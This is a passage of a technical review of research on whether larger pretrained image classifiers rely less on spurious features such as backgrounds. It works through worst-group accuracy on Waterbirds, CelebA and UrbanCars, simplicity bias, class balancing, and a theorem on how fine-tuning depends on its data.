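# Do Larger Pretrained Vision Models Rely Less on Spurious Features?

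## Spurious features, worst-group accuracy and the meanings of "larger"

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns from labelled examples and can pick up any visual pattern that correlates with the label in those examples. A pattern that does so but has nothing to do with what the label means is called a spurious feature. A classifier that relies on one can score well on pictures like those it learned from and fail badly on others. Most image classifiers now start from a pretrained model, a network already trained on a large general collection of images. The largest of these models have several billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and researchers disagree about whether the increase in model size has made spurious features less of a problem.

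The correct label for a picture of a gull in front of a bamboo forest is "waterbird", because of the bird's bill, feet and plumage. The bird is the core feature, which some authors call the causal or invariant feature. The forest has no bearing on the label. But most pictures of gulls show water, so a classifier that used only backgrounds would label most gulls correctly and call this one a landbird. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, define a feature as spurious if it predicts the label without a causal relation to it. Other authors use "shortcut" or "confounder" to mean much the same thing, and the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticizes how rarely researchers who use different terms compare their methods.

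Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) use a picture of this kind to explain groups in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. Every image has a label $y$ (waterbird or landbird) and a spurious feature, the background, with value $a$ (water or land). The pair $(y, a)$ is the image's group, so there are four groups. The minority groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, where the background points to the wrong label.

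Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training images:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Groups do not appear in this sum. A group that makes up 1% of the images has 1% of the weight, and a classifier can get that group entirely wrong at little cost to the average. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) makes the failure visible. It is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier $f$ does worst on, where $D_g$ is the set of test images in group $g$:

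$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g} \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g} \mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. A test set contains 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, with most cows on grass and most camels on sand. Three classifiers classify the following numbers of photographs correctly.

| Group | Images | Uses background only | Uses both cues | Uses animal only |
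| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cow on grass | 450 | 450 | 441 | 414 |
| Cow on sand | 50 | 0 | 30 | 46 |
| Camel on sand | 450 | 450 | 441 | 414 |
| Camel on grass | 50 | 0 | 20 | 46 |
| Average accuracy | | 90.0% | 93.2% | 92.0% |
| WGA | | 0% | 40% | 92% |

The classifier that uses both cues has the highest average accuracy of the three. But if half the cows stood on sand and half the camels on grass, its average would drop to 74%, while the classifier that uses only the animal would stay at 92%. We can identify the better of these two by WGA without guessing the new proportions. Low WGA doesn't always indicate reliance on a spurious feature, however, because accuracy on a group can also be low when its images are blurry or its class is rare.

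### Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars

Much of the dispute depends on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took photographs from a collection of 200 bird species that includes a pixel-level outline of each bird. They labeled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) "waterbirds", and every other species "landbirds". They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a dataset of locations. The water scenes were oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes were bamboo or broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds on land backgrounds. In the test set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds to provide enough minority images to measure accuracy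 on them.

The same researchers adapted CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the spurious feature. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the counts for both datasets.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
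| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on each dataset with ordinary training. It reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% WGA on Waterbirds, and 94.8% average accuracy and 41.1% WGA on CelebA. They weighted the Waterbirds test groups by their training shares to get the average, because they had balanced the test set. Yet the networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, including all 56 waterbirds on land. The Waterbirds network probably memorised those 56 images and learned little from them that carried over to new ones.

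The correlation in CelebA is lopsided, unlike the one in Waterbirds. About 94% of the blond people are women, but the non-blond people divide almost evenly between women and men. So a male face is strong evidence against blond hair (98% of the men are not blond), while a female face is weak evidence either way, and blond men are the one group for which gender is clearly misleading. The test set has only 180 blond men, so each one accounts for more than half a percentage point of WGA, and small differences between CelebA results mean little. Training settings also affect WGA. Izmailov and colleagues got 68.8% from ordinary training of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, almost nine points above the earlier figure for the same architecture.

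The Waterbirds training set also has more than three times as many landbirds as waterbirds, so a waterbird on land belongs to the rarer class as well as to a minority group. UrbanCars avoids this class imbalance. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) created the dataset by pasting a car into the middle of a scene and a second object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars (sedans, hatchbacks) from country cars (trucks, vans). The scene can be urban (an alley, a crosswalk) or rural (a forest road), and the object can be urban (a fireplug, a stop sign) or rural (a cow, a horse). The scene and the object each match the car's label 95% of the time, independently of each other. With two types each of car, scene and object, there are eight groups.

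Because the two cues are independent, both agree with the label in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the images in each class, each cue alone disagrees in 4.75%, and both disagree in 0.25%. The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) gives 4,000 training images per class, so about ten show an urban car in the countryside beside a cow. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a ResNet-50 with ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on images distributed like the training set and 20.0% WGA. Its accuracy fell by 8.3 points when only the background disagreed with the label, by 10.1 when only the object did, and by 61.4 when both did. The joint drop is more than three times the sum of the other two, presumably because the model can still use one cue to get the right answer when only the other is misleading.

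### Simplicity bias

The bird is in plain view in every Waterbirds image, and a network could learn from it. Training favours the background partly because of simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-based training to use easily extracted features before harder ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, always a zero with a car or a one with a truck, so either half was enough to give the label. The trained networks used only the digit. Their performance fell to chance when the digits were shuffled between images, but stayed intact when the photographs were shuffled. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a version of this for a two-layer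 network. The label there depends on two inputs jointly, and a third input agrees with the label most of the time. The network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. If examples where the third input disagrees with the label are rare enough, accuracy on them goes to zero, even with enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent. When such examples keep a constant share of the data, as in Waterbirds, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule without forgetting the shortcut.

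The amount of data changes which feature wins. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner as choosing the predictor $p$ that minimises

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, $N$ is the number of training examples and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that its errors cost. With few examples the first term dominates and "water means waterbird" wins. With more examples the fit matters more, and a complicated predictor that looks at the bird can pay for itself. The same sum can also favour a complicated spurious cue once $N$ is large enough, so more data is no guarantee. Nor is simplicity bias always harmful: in experiments with digits and a spurious pixel, *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) found that the standard optimiser, which has the stronger bias, did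 better than a rival while the pixel was faint and worse once it was bright.

### Kinds of pretraining and ways to use the result

Pretraining comes in three main kinds. In supervised pretraining, the network learns to predict each image's class label. The labelled images may come from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, or from JFT, Google's private collection of 300 million images. Self-supervised pretraining needs no labels, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes its two usual methods. A contrastive method makes two altered copies of an image and trains the network to give them similar embeddings (internal descriptions) and to keep the embeddings of different images apart. Masked image modelling hides a large share of an image's patches and trains the network to reconstruct them. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest self-supervised models, which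 Meta scaled to 7 billion parameters.

Image-caption pretraining trains models on web images and the text that already accompanies them. CLIP, the best-known family, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that an image and its caption are close together in a shared space. OpenAI trained the original on 400 million pairs. Any visual cue that correlates with the words of a caption helps the model match the image to it, even if the words don't refer to that cue.

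There are also three common ways to put a pretrained model to work, and they differ in how much the task's own data can shape the classifier. Zero-shot classification uses none of it. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, write it as

$$f(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \text{sim}(\phi_I(x), \phi_T(t_c))$$

where $t_c$ is a short text for class $c$, the two $\phi$ are the image and text encoders, and sim is the cosine of the angle between their outputs. The wording needs some care. For UrbanCars they used texts such as "a photo of a sedan car", because the word "urban" would have matched the street as well as the vehicle.

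The next option is to keep the network fixed and fit a new last layer, which is often called linear probing. The task's data determines how this layer weighs the features the network already computes, but cannot add new ones. Last-layer retraining, or DFR, is the variant that fits the layer on group-balanced data. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, so the network can gain or lose features, and correlations in the task's data can influence the whole network. Waterbirds results from a fine-tuned model and a zero-shot model therefore measure different things, even though the test images are the same.

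### What "larger" can mean

"Larger" can mean that a model has more parameters, as in Pham and colleagues' comparison of networks of different depth and width, some pretrained and some trained from scratch. It can also refer to the amount of pretraining data. The 194 models compared by Sarridis and colleagues vary in both, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and training sets of 13 million to 12.8 billion samples. Pretraining data can also differ in quality. Curated data is web data that someone has filtered or balanced before pretraining, for instance by dropping pairs whose caption fits the image poorly. Because filtering removes pairs, improving a dataset's quality can make it smaller.

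These quantities tend to rise together, which makes many comparisons hard to interpret. For example, Li and colleagues tested two CLIP models, one of which is a larger network and was also trained on 2 billion image-text pairs instead of 400 million. Any difference between the two could come from either change.

The source of a spurious correlation matters just as much. In Waterbirds, the researchers built the correlation into the task's training set, where it holds for 95% of images. A zero-shot model isn't trained on that set, so if it still does worse on waterbirds on land, either those images are harder or the model learned the association in pretraining. Li and colleagues found a likely case of an association learned in pretraining. Many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. When they added a similar watermark to all of ImageNet's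 validation images, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Three CLIP models, tested zero-shot, lost only 3.6 to 4.9 points, but their accuracy on actual cartons rose by 12 to 16 points, so they too had linked the watermark to cartons. A plausible source is LAION, the public web collection used to train two of the three, where carton pictures often have such watermarks. Outsiders can't check the third model's training data, which is OpenAI's private collection. CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs sorted by background, also tests for correlations learned in pretraining.

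The two origins can also overlap. Gulls appear over water in web images as well as in Waterbirds, so a CLIP model may have already learned this correlation before it is fine-tuned on Waterbirds.

Researchers have taken three positions on this evidence. The first is that bigger models with more and better pretraining rely less on spurious features. The second is that pretraining at any scale cannot undo a bias in the fine-tuning data. The third is that models trained on web captions rely on spurious features of their own.

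## The case that larger pretrained models rely less on spurious features

Researchers who expect larger pretrained models to rely less on spurious features had to answer an early result that suggested the opposite. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) reported that as the size of models trained on CelebA and Waterbirds increased, average accuracy rose but worst-group accuracy (WGA) fell.

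They did not use ordinary training. They divided each image's loss by its group's share of the training set, $\hat{p}_g$, and minimised

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat{p}_{g_i}}\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

which gives all four groups equal weight. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. For CelebA they trained a ten-layer ResNet and increased its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds they kept a pretrained ResNet-18 fixed, combined its features at random into $m$ new ones and fitted a logistic regression to those, with $m$ between 1 and 10,000.

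The narrowest CelebA network was too small to fit its training data and misclassified 12.4% of the worst group's training images, but its WGA on the test set was 74.4%. Overparameterised networks, which are large enough to fit every training image, fell below 40%. On Waterbirds, WGA peaked at 73.4% with 90 random features, and no model that fit the whole training set exceeded 57.6%.

### Memorised minority images

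Sagawa and colleagues' explanation depends on how many images a model has to memorise. A small model can't memorise much, so if it relied on the background, it would make large errors on the heavily weighted minority images. Training therefore pushes it towards using the bird. A large model can reach zero loss either by using the background and memorising the few exceptions, or by using the bird and memorising every image in which the bird is hard to make out. At zero loss the group weights no longer matter, so the result depends on which of these solutions gradient-based training tends to find.

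They proved a version of this for a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features that are useful only for memorising. Training there converges to the smallest weights $w$ that separate the classes. Suppose that $n_{\min}$ of the $n$ training examples belong to minority groups. Then some separator that ignores the core feature satisfies the first inequality below, and every separator that ignores the spurious feature satisfies the second:

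$$\|w\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2} \qquad\qquad \|w\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}$$

Here the $\gamma$s are constants and $\sigma^2$ is the size of the noise. The penalty for relying on the spurious feature grows with the number of exceptions, while the penalty for relying on a noisy core feature grows with the size of the whole dataset. When exceptions are rare, the spurious feature has the smaller penalty. The theorem built on this shows that worst-group error is at least two thirds, but it requires at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples to be in the majority, a far more lopsided split than in Waterbirds. In simulations, a 90% majority was enough to make larger models worse.

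Sagawa and colleagues found that larger networks had higher worst-group accuracy than smaller ones, reaching 84.9%, when all groups in CelebA were equal in size. They balanced the groups by discarding images until each was as small as the group of blond men, which left 3.4% of the data.

Larger models also did no worse under ordinary training, but only because WGA was poor at every size, below 50% on CelebA and about 56% on Waterbirds. Without the extra weight on minority images, the small models presumably relied on the spurious feature too. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this from ordinary training, since using a spurious feature can lower the loss on test data with the same correlation as the training data.

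### Depth, width and pretraining

Reweighting requires group labels, which many datasets lack, so Pham and colleagues studied ordinary training. They compared ResNets of 18 to 152 layers and VGG networks (an older convolutional design) of different depths. They also varied the width of ResNet-18 and of MobileNet, a small network for phones, and both the depth and width of the text model BERT. They fine-tuned pretrained versions of all of these, and trained ResNets and BERT models from scratch for comparison. Within each series they kept the settings the same and trained until training accuracy was close to 100%. They also reshuffled images between the training and test sets to check that the trends did not depend on a particular split.

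Besides Waterbirds and blond hair, they used two more tasks. One was a second CelebA task, in which the label is lipstick and the spurious feature is earrings. The other was MultiNLI, a text dataset in which words such as "never" correlate with one sentence contradicting another.

Worst-group error fell steadily on Waterbirds and MultiNLI as the pretrained models grew in depth or width, but it hardly changed on either CelebA task. Models trained from scratch did worse, and their size made no difference on any task.

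Worst-group error on Waterbirds fell by "approximately 18.39%" from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, but Pham and colleagues don't specify whether this means percentage points or a share of the original error. Their summary table implies an error of about 60% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, although they don't name the network. Starting from 60%, the error would fall to about 42% if the drop is in percentage points, or about 49% if it is relative. Either way, the largest ResNet would still misclassify a large part of its worst group.

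These results don't contradict the 2020 paper, which used a different loss. Pham and colleagues also repeated that paper's experiments with ordinary training instead of reweighting, and larger models did no worse there either. Their new finding is that size helps when the network is pretrained, at least on Waterbirds. ImageNet has dozens of bird classes and none for hair colour, which may be why size didn't help on CelebA.

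Comparisons across papers are less reliable than comparisons within a series. In Pham and colleagues' table, ordinary training has a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 39.5% on Waterbirds and 58.4% on CelebA, whereas the paper that introduced both benchmarks reported a lower WGA on CelebA than on Waterbirds.

### A larger pretraining set

Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, varied both model size and pretraining data. They fine-tuned vision transformers (ViTs), which split an image into square patches and let each patch draw on information from all the others, and compared them with BiT, a family of ResNets. Some models were pretrained on ImageNet-1k (1.3 million images) and others on ImageNet-21k (12.8 million). The table gives WGA in percent after ordinary training.

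| Model | Parameters | Waterbirds, ImageNet-1k | Waterbirds, ImageNet-21k | CelebA grey hair, ImageNet-1k | CelebA grey hair, ImageNet-21k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, tiny | 5.6M | 41.8 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 88.6 |
| Transformer, small | 21.8M | 46.7 | 85.5 | 87.1 | 91.5 |
| Transformer, base | 86.1M | 44.6 | 89.3 | 88.0 | 94.1 |
| BiT R50x1 | 23.5M | 63.5 | 75.1 | 90.9 | 87.7 |
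| BiT R101x1 | 42.5M | 64.9 | 77.5 | 90.2 | 89.3 |
| BiT R50x3 | 211M | 60.3 | 80.5 | 88.3 | 89.8 |

With ImageNet-21k pretraining, worst-group accuracy (WGA) on Waterbirds rises with model size in both families. With ImageNet-1k pretraining it doesn't, and the largest BiT does worse than one with a ninth of its parameters. This is hard to reconcile with Pham and colleagues' result, since their ResNets were pretrained on ordinary ImageNet and still improved with depth. Differences in training settings may explain the discrepancy.

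The pretraining set appears to make a very large difference for transformers, almost 45 points for the base model. Part of that gap may come from image augmentation, because the ImageNet-1k transformers are DeiT models, which have the same architecture as ViTs but were pretrained with different augmentation. In the cleaner BiT comparison, the larger set adds 12 to 20 points. ImageNet-21k also has about twenty times as many classes as ImageNet-1k, so the gain need not come from the number of images alone.

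Like the small models of 2020, the tiny ViT failed to fit its training set, classifying only 81.6% of the worst group's training images correctly. The 2020 models that underfit in this way had the best worst-group accuracy, but they were trained with the reweighted loss. The tiny ViT was trained the ordinary way and did worse than the larger ViTs.

The base ViT was also fine-tuned for longer (2,000 steps) than the smaller ViTs (1,000) and the BiT models (500). On Waterbirds, 500 steps are about 53 passes through the data. The small ViT stopped improving on minority images after about 50 passes, so shorter training probably explains little of BiT's deficit.

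### Grey hair and blond hair

The CelebA figures in that table look far too high compared with those from other studies. Even the tiny ViT has a WGA of 88.6% (or 84.6% in the paper's appendix), while ordinary training in other studies usually gives less than 60%. *$A^2$* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) got just 31.1% from a linear probe on the smallest version of DINOv2, the self-supervised predecessor of DINOv3.

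Most of the difference comes from the task. Ghosal and colleagues trained their models to distinguish grey hair from other hair, whereas the usual task uses blond hair. Their training set has 4,010 grey-haired people, of whom 3,208 are men, so a fifth of the class are women, who are counterexamples to the link between hair colour and gender. In the usual task, the counterexamples are blond men, who make up fewer than 6% of the blond people.

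Relying on gender therefore causes far more errors in one task than in the other. Ghosal and colleagues put the grey-hair correlation at about 0.8 in both directions, so labelling every man grey-haired would misclassify roughly a fifth of the men. Labelling every man non-blond misclassifies only 2% of the men, or less than 1% of the training set. Ordinary training penalises the first shortcut heavily and the second hardly at all, so high WGA on grey hair is weak evidence that a model would avoid relying on the stronger correlation in the blond-hair task. The smallest BiT model with ImageNet-1k pretraining already gets 90.9%, and the larger ones do slightly worse.

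Rammohan and colleagues' accuracies for each group show another difficulty with blond hair. Their probe correctly classified 95.1% of non-blond women but only 78.8% of blond women, although most blond people in CelebA are women. Blond hair is the rarer class, and a classifier that is biased towards the common class loses accuracy on blond people of both sexes.

### Class balancing

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that this imbalance between classes can hide the benefit of scale. They fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, a modern convolutional network, with 3.4 to 88 million parameters, all pretrained on ImageNet-1k. They compared several ways of balancing the classes without group labels. Subsetting discards images of the larger class until both classes are the same size. Upsampling draws images of the smaller class more often. A mixture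 of the two discards some images of the larger class and then upsamples the smaller one.

The best method depends on whether the minority group is in the larger or smaller class. On Waterbirds, subsetting removes more than two thirds of the landbirds, cutting the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. On CelebA, it keeps every blond man and raises their share of the training set from 0.9% to about 2.9%. Upsampling on CelebA repeats the same few blond men so often that the network probably memorises them, and WGA collapses over a long training run. With the largest ConvNeXt-V2, the mixture did best on Waterbirds, at 81.1% WGA, and subsetting did best on CelebA, at 74.1%.

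With suitable balancing, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy (WGA). The gains reached 12 points among models that fit their whole training set and 40 points among models that didn't. The latter group includes BERT on MultiNLI, a dataset whose classes are already balanced. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable balancing method, WGA stayed flat or fell as models grew.

LaBonte and colleagues also reran Pham and colleagues' ResNets. Class balancing made the trend on Waterbirds much more favourable to large models. On CelebA it raised WGA at every size but produced no trend with size, whereas ConvNeXt-V2 improved as it grew. LaBonte and colleagues mistakenly attribute the harm from width in the 2020 paper to ordinary training, when it appeared under the reweighted loss.

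LaBonte and colleagues conclude that scale helps only with class balancing. That is too strong as a general rule, because Ghosal and colleagues' ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k gained almost 18 points on Waterbirds from tiny to base without class balancing. Their models pretrained on ImageNet-1k, also trained without balancing, didn't gain from size. Balancing may matter most when the pretraining set is small.

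### DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2

The comparison also extends to newer encoders with up to a billion parameters. Rammohan and colleagues fitted linear probes to four sizes of DINOv2, all pretrained on the same 142 million images. They used Waterbirds and a dataset of cats and dogs. In the second dataset, every training cat is indoors and every training dog is outdoors, and the test set reverses the pairing. They also measured how much of the last layer's attention (the weight it gives to each part of the image) falls within a box around the bird.

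| DINOv2 model | Parameters | Waterbirds WGA, ordinary probe | Waterbirds WGA, group-balanced probe | Cats and dogs WGA, ordinary probe | Attention on the bird |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S | 21M | 72.7% | 90.4% | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| ViT-B | 86M | 84.0% | 94.0% | 68.2% | 76.4% |
| ViT-L | 300M | 89.3% | 97.1% | 79.2% | 65.0% |
| ViT-G | 1.1B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 76.8% | 60.8% |

This is the clearest evidence that size helps, because the pretraining data stay the same and the ordinary probe doesn't correct for groups or classes. On Waterbirds, ViT-G scores 20 points higher than ViT-S. Some of that gain is possible without more parameters. When Rammohan and colleagues enlarged the same images from 224 to 518 pixels a side, ViT-S rose from 72.7% to 81.6%, closing most of the gap to ViT-B.

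Encoders trained on captions do much worse at the same size. In the same study, a ViT-L CLIP model got 69.2% from an ordinary probe, 20 points below DINOv2. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested ViT-B versions of CLIP and of SigLIP 2, a caption-trained model from 2025. Linear probes got 61.6% for CLIP and 67.4% for SigLIP 2, and fine-tuning raised these to 72.6% and 70.3%. Ghosal and colleagues' base ViT had reached 89.3% with an older kind of pretraining on far fewer images than CLIP's.

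Zaazou and Thomas offer a possible reason. They pasted objects onto backgrounds and compared the embedding of each combined image with the sum of the embeddings of its two parts. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, both trained on captions, but 0.66 for DINOv2. In the caption-trained models, the background remains a nearly separate component of the embedding, so a linear probe can easily detect it.

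The evidence for DINOv3 is less direct. Siméoni and colleagues report that linear probes on DINOv3 beat those on DINOv2 by 10 points on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, 6 on sketches and 13 on ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions. These tests change the style or viewpoint of the images but, unlike Waterbirds, don't include a training set in which a misleading cue correlates with the label.

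Scores for frozen encoders also depend on how the researcher fits the probe. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports gains from first whitening the features, which means transforming them to be uncorrelated with equal variance. For the original DINO on CelebA, standardising each feature worked about as well. A difference of a few points between encoders in separate papers may therefore come from preprocessing.

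### From better features to less reliance

Pham et al. and Ghosal et al. argue that larger models with more pretraining depend less on spurious features because they start from better features and overfit less. In their account, these models generalise during fine-tuning from the few images that break the correlation, while weaker models only memorise those images. Pham et al. advise anyone without group labels to use a larger pretrained model.

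The experiments support the claim that pretraining makes size useful, since networks trained from scratch gained nothing from being larger. They provide weaker evidence about how much of the benefit comes from better features. A group-balanced probe on the smallest DINOv2 already gets 90.4% on Waterbirds, so even that model represents the bird well. Size improves the ordinary probe much more than the balanced one, which suggests that larger models represent the bird in a way that is easier for a probe to use.

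Ghosal and colleagues tested the claim about counterexamples by removing waterbirds on land from the training set. With 90% of them gone, the smallest BiT's worst-group accuracy (WGA) fell nearly to chance, while the small ViT's declined more slowly. Both models still needed some counterexamples. When Zaazou and Thomas removed all minority images from Waterbirds, WGA fell to 24.5% for a linear probe on CLIP and 21.9% for one on SigLIP 2, well below chance. Fine-tuning didn't help. The cats and dogs in Rammohan and colleagues' training set also include no counterexamples, yet WGA rose by 23 points from ViT-S to ViT-L, so better generalisation from counterexamples can't explain that gain.

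A model could also have a higher WGA because it is better at recognising birds in general, not because it relies less on the background. Ghosal and colleagues checked this by pasting each bird onto both a water scene and a land scene. When the base ViT classified one version correctly, it gave the other the same label 93.9% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the tiny ViT and 71.9% for the base transformer with ImageNet-1k pretraining. This is direct evidence that the base ViT relies less on the background. The percentages may be slightly too high for all of the models, because the test used 11,788 pairs, which is the number of images in the whole of Waterbirds, so it probably included birds from the training set.

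Ghosal and colleagues attribute the ViTs' advantage to attention. In their base ViT, patches throughout the image attend most to the beak, claws and feathers, and WGA fell when they allowed patches to attend only to near neighbours. But they imposed this limit only at test time, on a network trained without it, so some loss of accuracy was likely anyway. The DINOv2 results are also evidence that attention doesn't explain the benefit of size, because attention on the bird falls from 82.0% to 60.8% as WGA rises. Rammohan and colleagues attribute the advantage of large models to richer descriptions of each patch. When they cropped images around the areas that ViT-S attended to most and passed the crops to ViT-G, WGA was 94.4%, compared with 89.9% when ViT-G's own attention determined the crops.

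The evidence supports Pham and colleagues' practical advice well for Waterbirds but much less for CelebA. Their own larger models were no better at recognising blond men, and ConvNeXt-V2 improved with size only after LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes.

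## The case that pretraining cannot undo a bias in the fine-tuning data

In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) propose a rule of thumb that pretraining helps a model handle images unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, but doesn't correct a bias in that data. They argue that more pretraining data or a larger model won't change this. If they are right, the gains with model size on Waterbirds need another explanation, because the bias in Waterbirds is in the fine-tuning data.

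### In-support and out-of-support shifts

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on (the reference distribution) and the images it has to classify later (the shifted distribution). Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a shift in-support if every image from the shifted distribution could reasonably have come from the reference distribution, so that only the frequencies change. In their example, 90% of the cats in a set of pet photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. Reversing those proportions is an in-support shift because the reference data already included some outdoor cats and indoor dogs. An out-of-support shift introduces images that the reference distribution could not reasonably have produced, such as night photographs for a model trained only on daytime ones.

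Waterbirds and CelebA both test in-support shifts, because all four groups appear in their training sets. Rammohan and colleagues' test on cats and dogs was out-of-support, since its training set had no images of cats outdoors. The gains of larger DINOv2 models on that test are therefore consistent with the rule of thumb.

### Effective robustness

A model that is better at everything will usually do better on shifted images too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues subtract this general improvement by using effective robustness, a measure from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). For many shifts, the reference accuracy of a model trained from scratch predicts its shifted accuracy well, whatever its architecture. The relationship is close to a straight line once both accuracies have gone through $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution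 function. Fitting the line to models trained from scratch gives a slope $\hat a$ and an intercept $\hat b$. The effective robustness of a pretrained model $M$ is its distance above the prediction:

$$\text{ER}(M) = \text{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(M) - \Phi\big(\hat a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{ref}}(M)) + \hat b\big)$$

Suppose the slope is 1 and the intercept is −0.5. A model with 84.1% reference accuracy should get 69.1% on the shifted images, and a model with 97.7% should get 93.3%. A pretrained model that matches the second pair exactly has zero effective robustness, even though it beats the first model by 24 points on the shifted images. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) would include that whole gain. So a larger model could improve a lot on Waterbirds without contradicting Cohen-Wang and colleagues, as long as its average accuracy rose by the corresponding amount.

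*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports a similar mixed result across seven datasets. Pretrained weights improved performance overall and for the worst-off groups but did not consistently narrow the gap between groups.

The measure also depends on a linear trend in which models with higher reference accuracy do better on the shifted images. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), models trained on digits with a spurious colour followed this trend when few labels were wrong, but the trend reversed when more were wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose shifts for which the usual trend was strong.

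### Theorem 4.1

The theoretical part of the argument concerns a linear classifier with weights $w$. It has labels $y = \pm 1$ and minimises the logistic loss on the reference data $S$:

$$L(w) = \sum_{(x,y)\in S} \log\big(1 + e^{-y\,w^\top x}\big)$$

Cohen-Wang and colleagues make two assumptions. The training inputs lie in a subspace $W$ that is smaller than the whole input space, which means that the data lack some kinds of variation. And the loss has a minimum at some finite set of weights. The gradient is

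$$\nabla L(w) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \frac{y}{1 + e^{\,y\,w^\top x}}\; x$$

Every term is a training input multiplied by a number, so every step of gradient descent moves the weights in a direction inside $W$. The part of the initial weights orthogonal to $W$ therefore never changes. Its product with every training input is zero, so it has no influence on the loss or on the steps that follow either. Inside $W$ the loss is strictly convex, because moving the weights in any direction there changes the score of at least one training input. It has a single minimum in $W$, which we can call $w^*$, and gradient descent with a small enough step size reaches it from any starting point. The fine-tuned weights are

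$$\hat w = w^* + \text{proj}_{W^\perp} w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the fine-tuning data. Pretraining, which supplies $w_{\text{init}}$, can only affect the second.

For example, suppose 100 training pictures have three features. The first two, one core and one spurious, are each +1 or −1. The core feature is hard to read, so it matches the label in only 80 pictures, while the spurious feature matches in 90, independently of the first. Both match in 72 pictures, only the core feature in 8, only the spurious feature in 18 and neither in 2. The third feature appears only at night and is zero in all 100 pictures. The best weight for each of the first two features is the logarithm of its odds of matching the label, which is $\log(80/20) = 1.39$ for the core feature and $\log(90/10) = 2.20$ for the spurious one.

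| Weights | Core | Spurious | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After pretraining | 5.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| After fine-tuning from those weights | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.00 |
| After training from zero | 1.39 | 2.20 | 0.00 |

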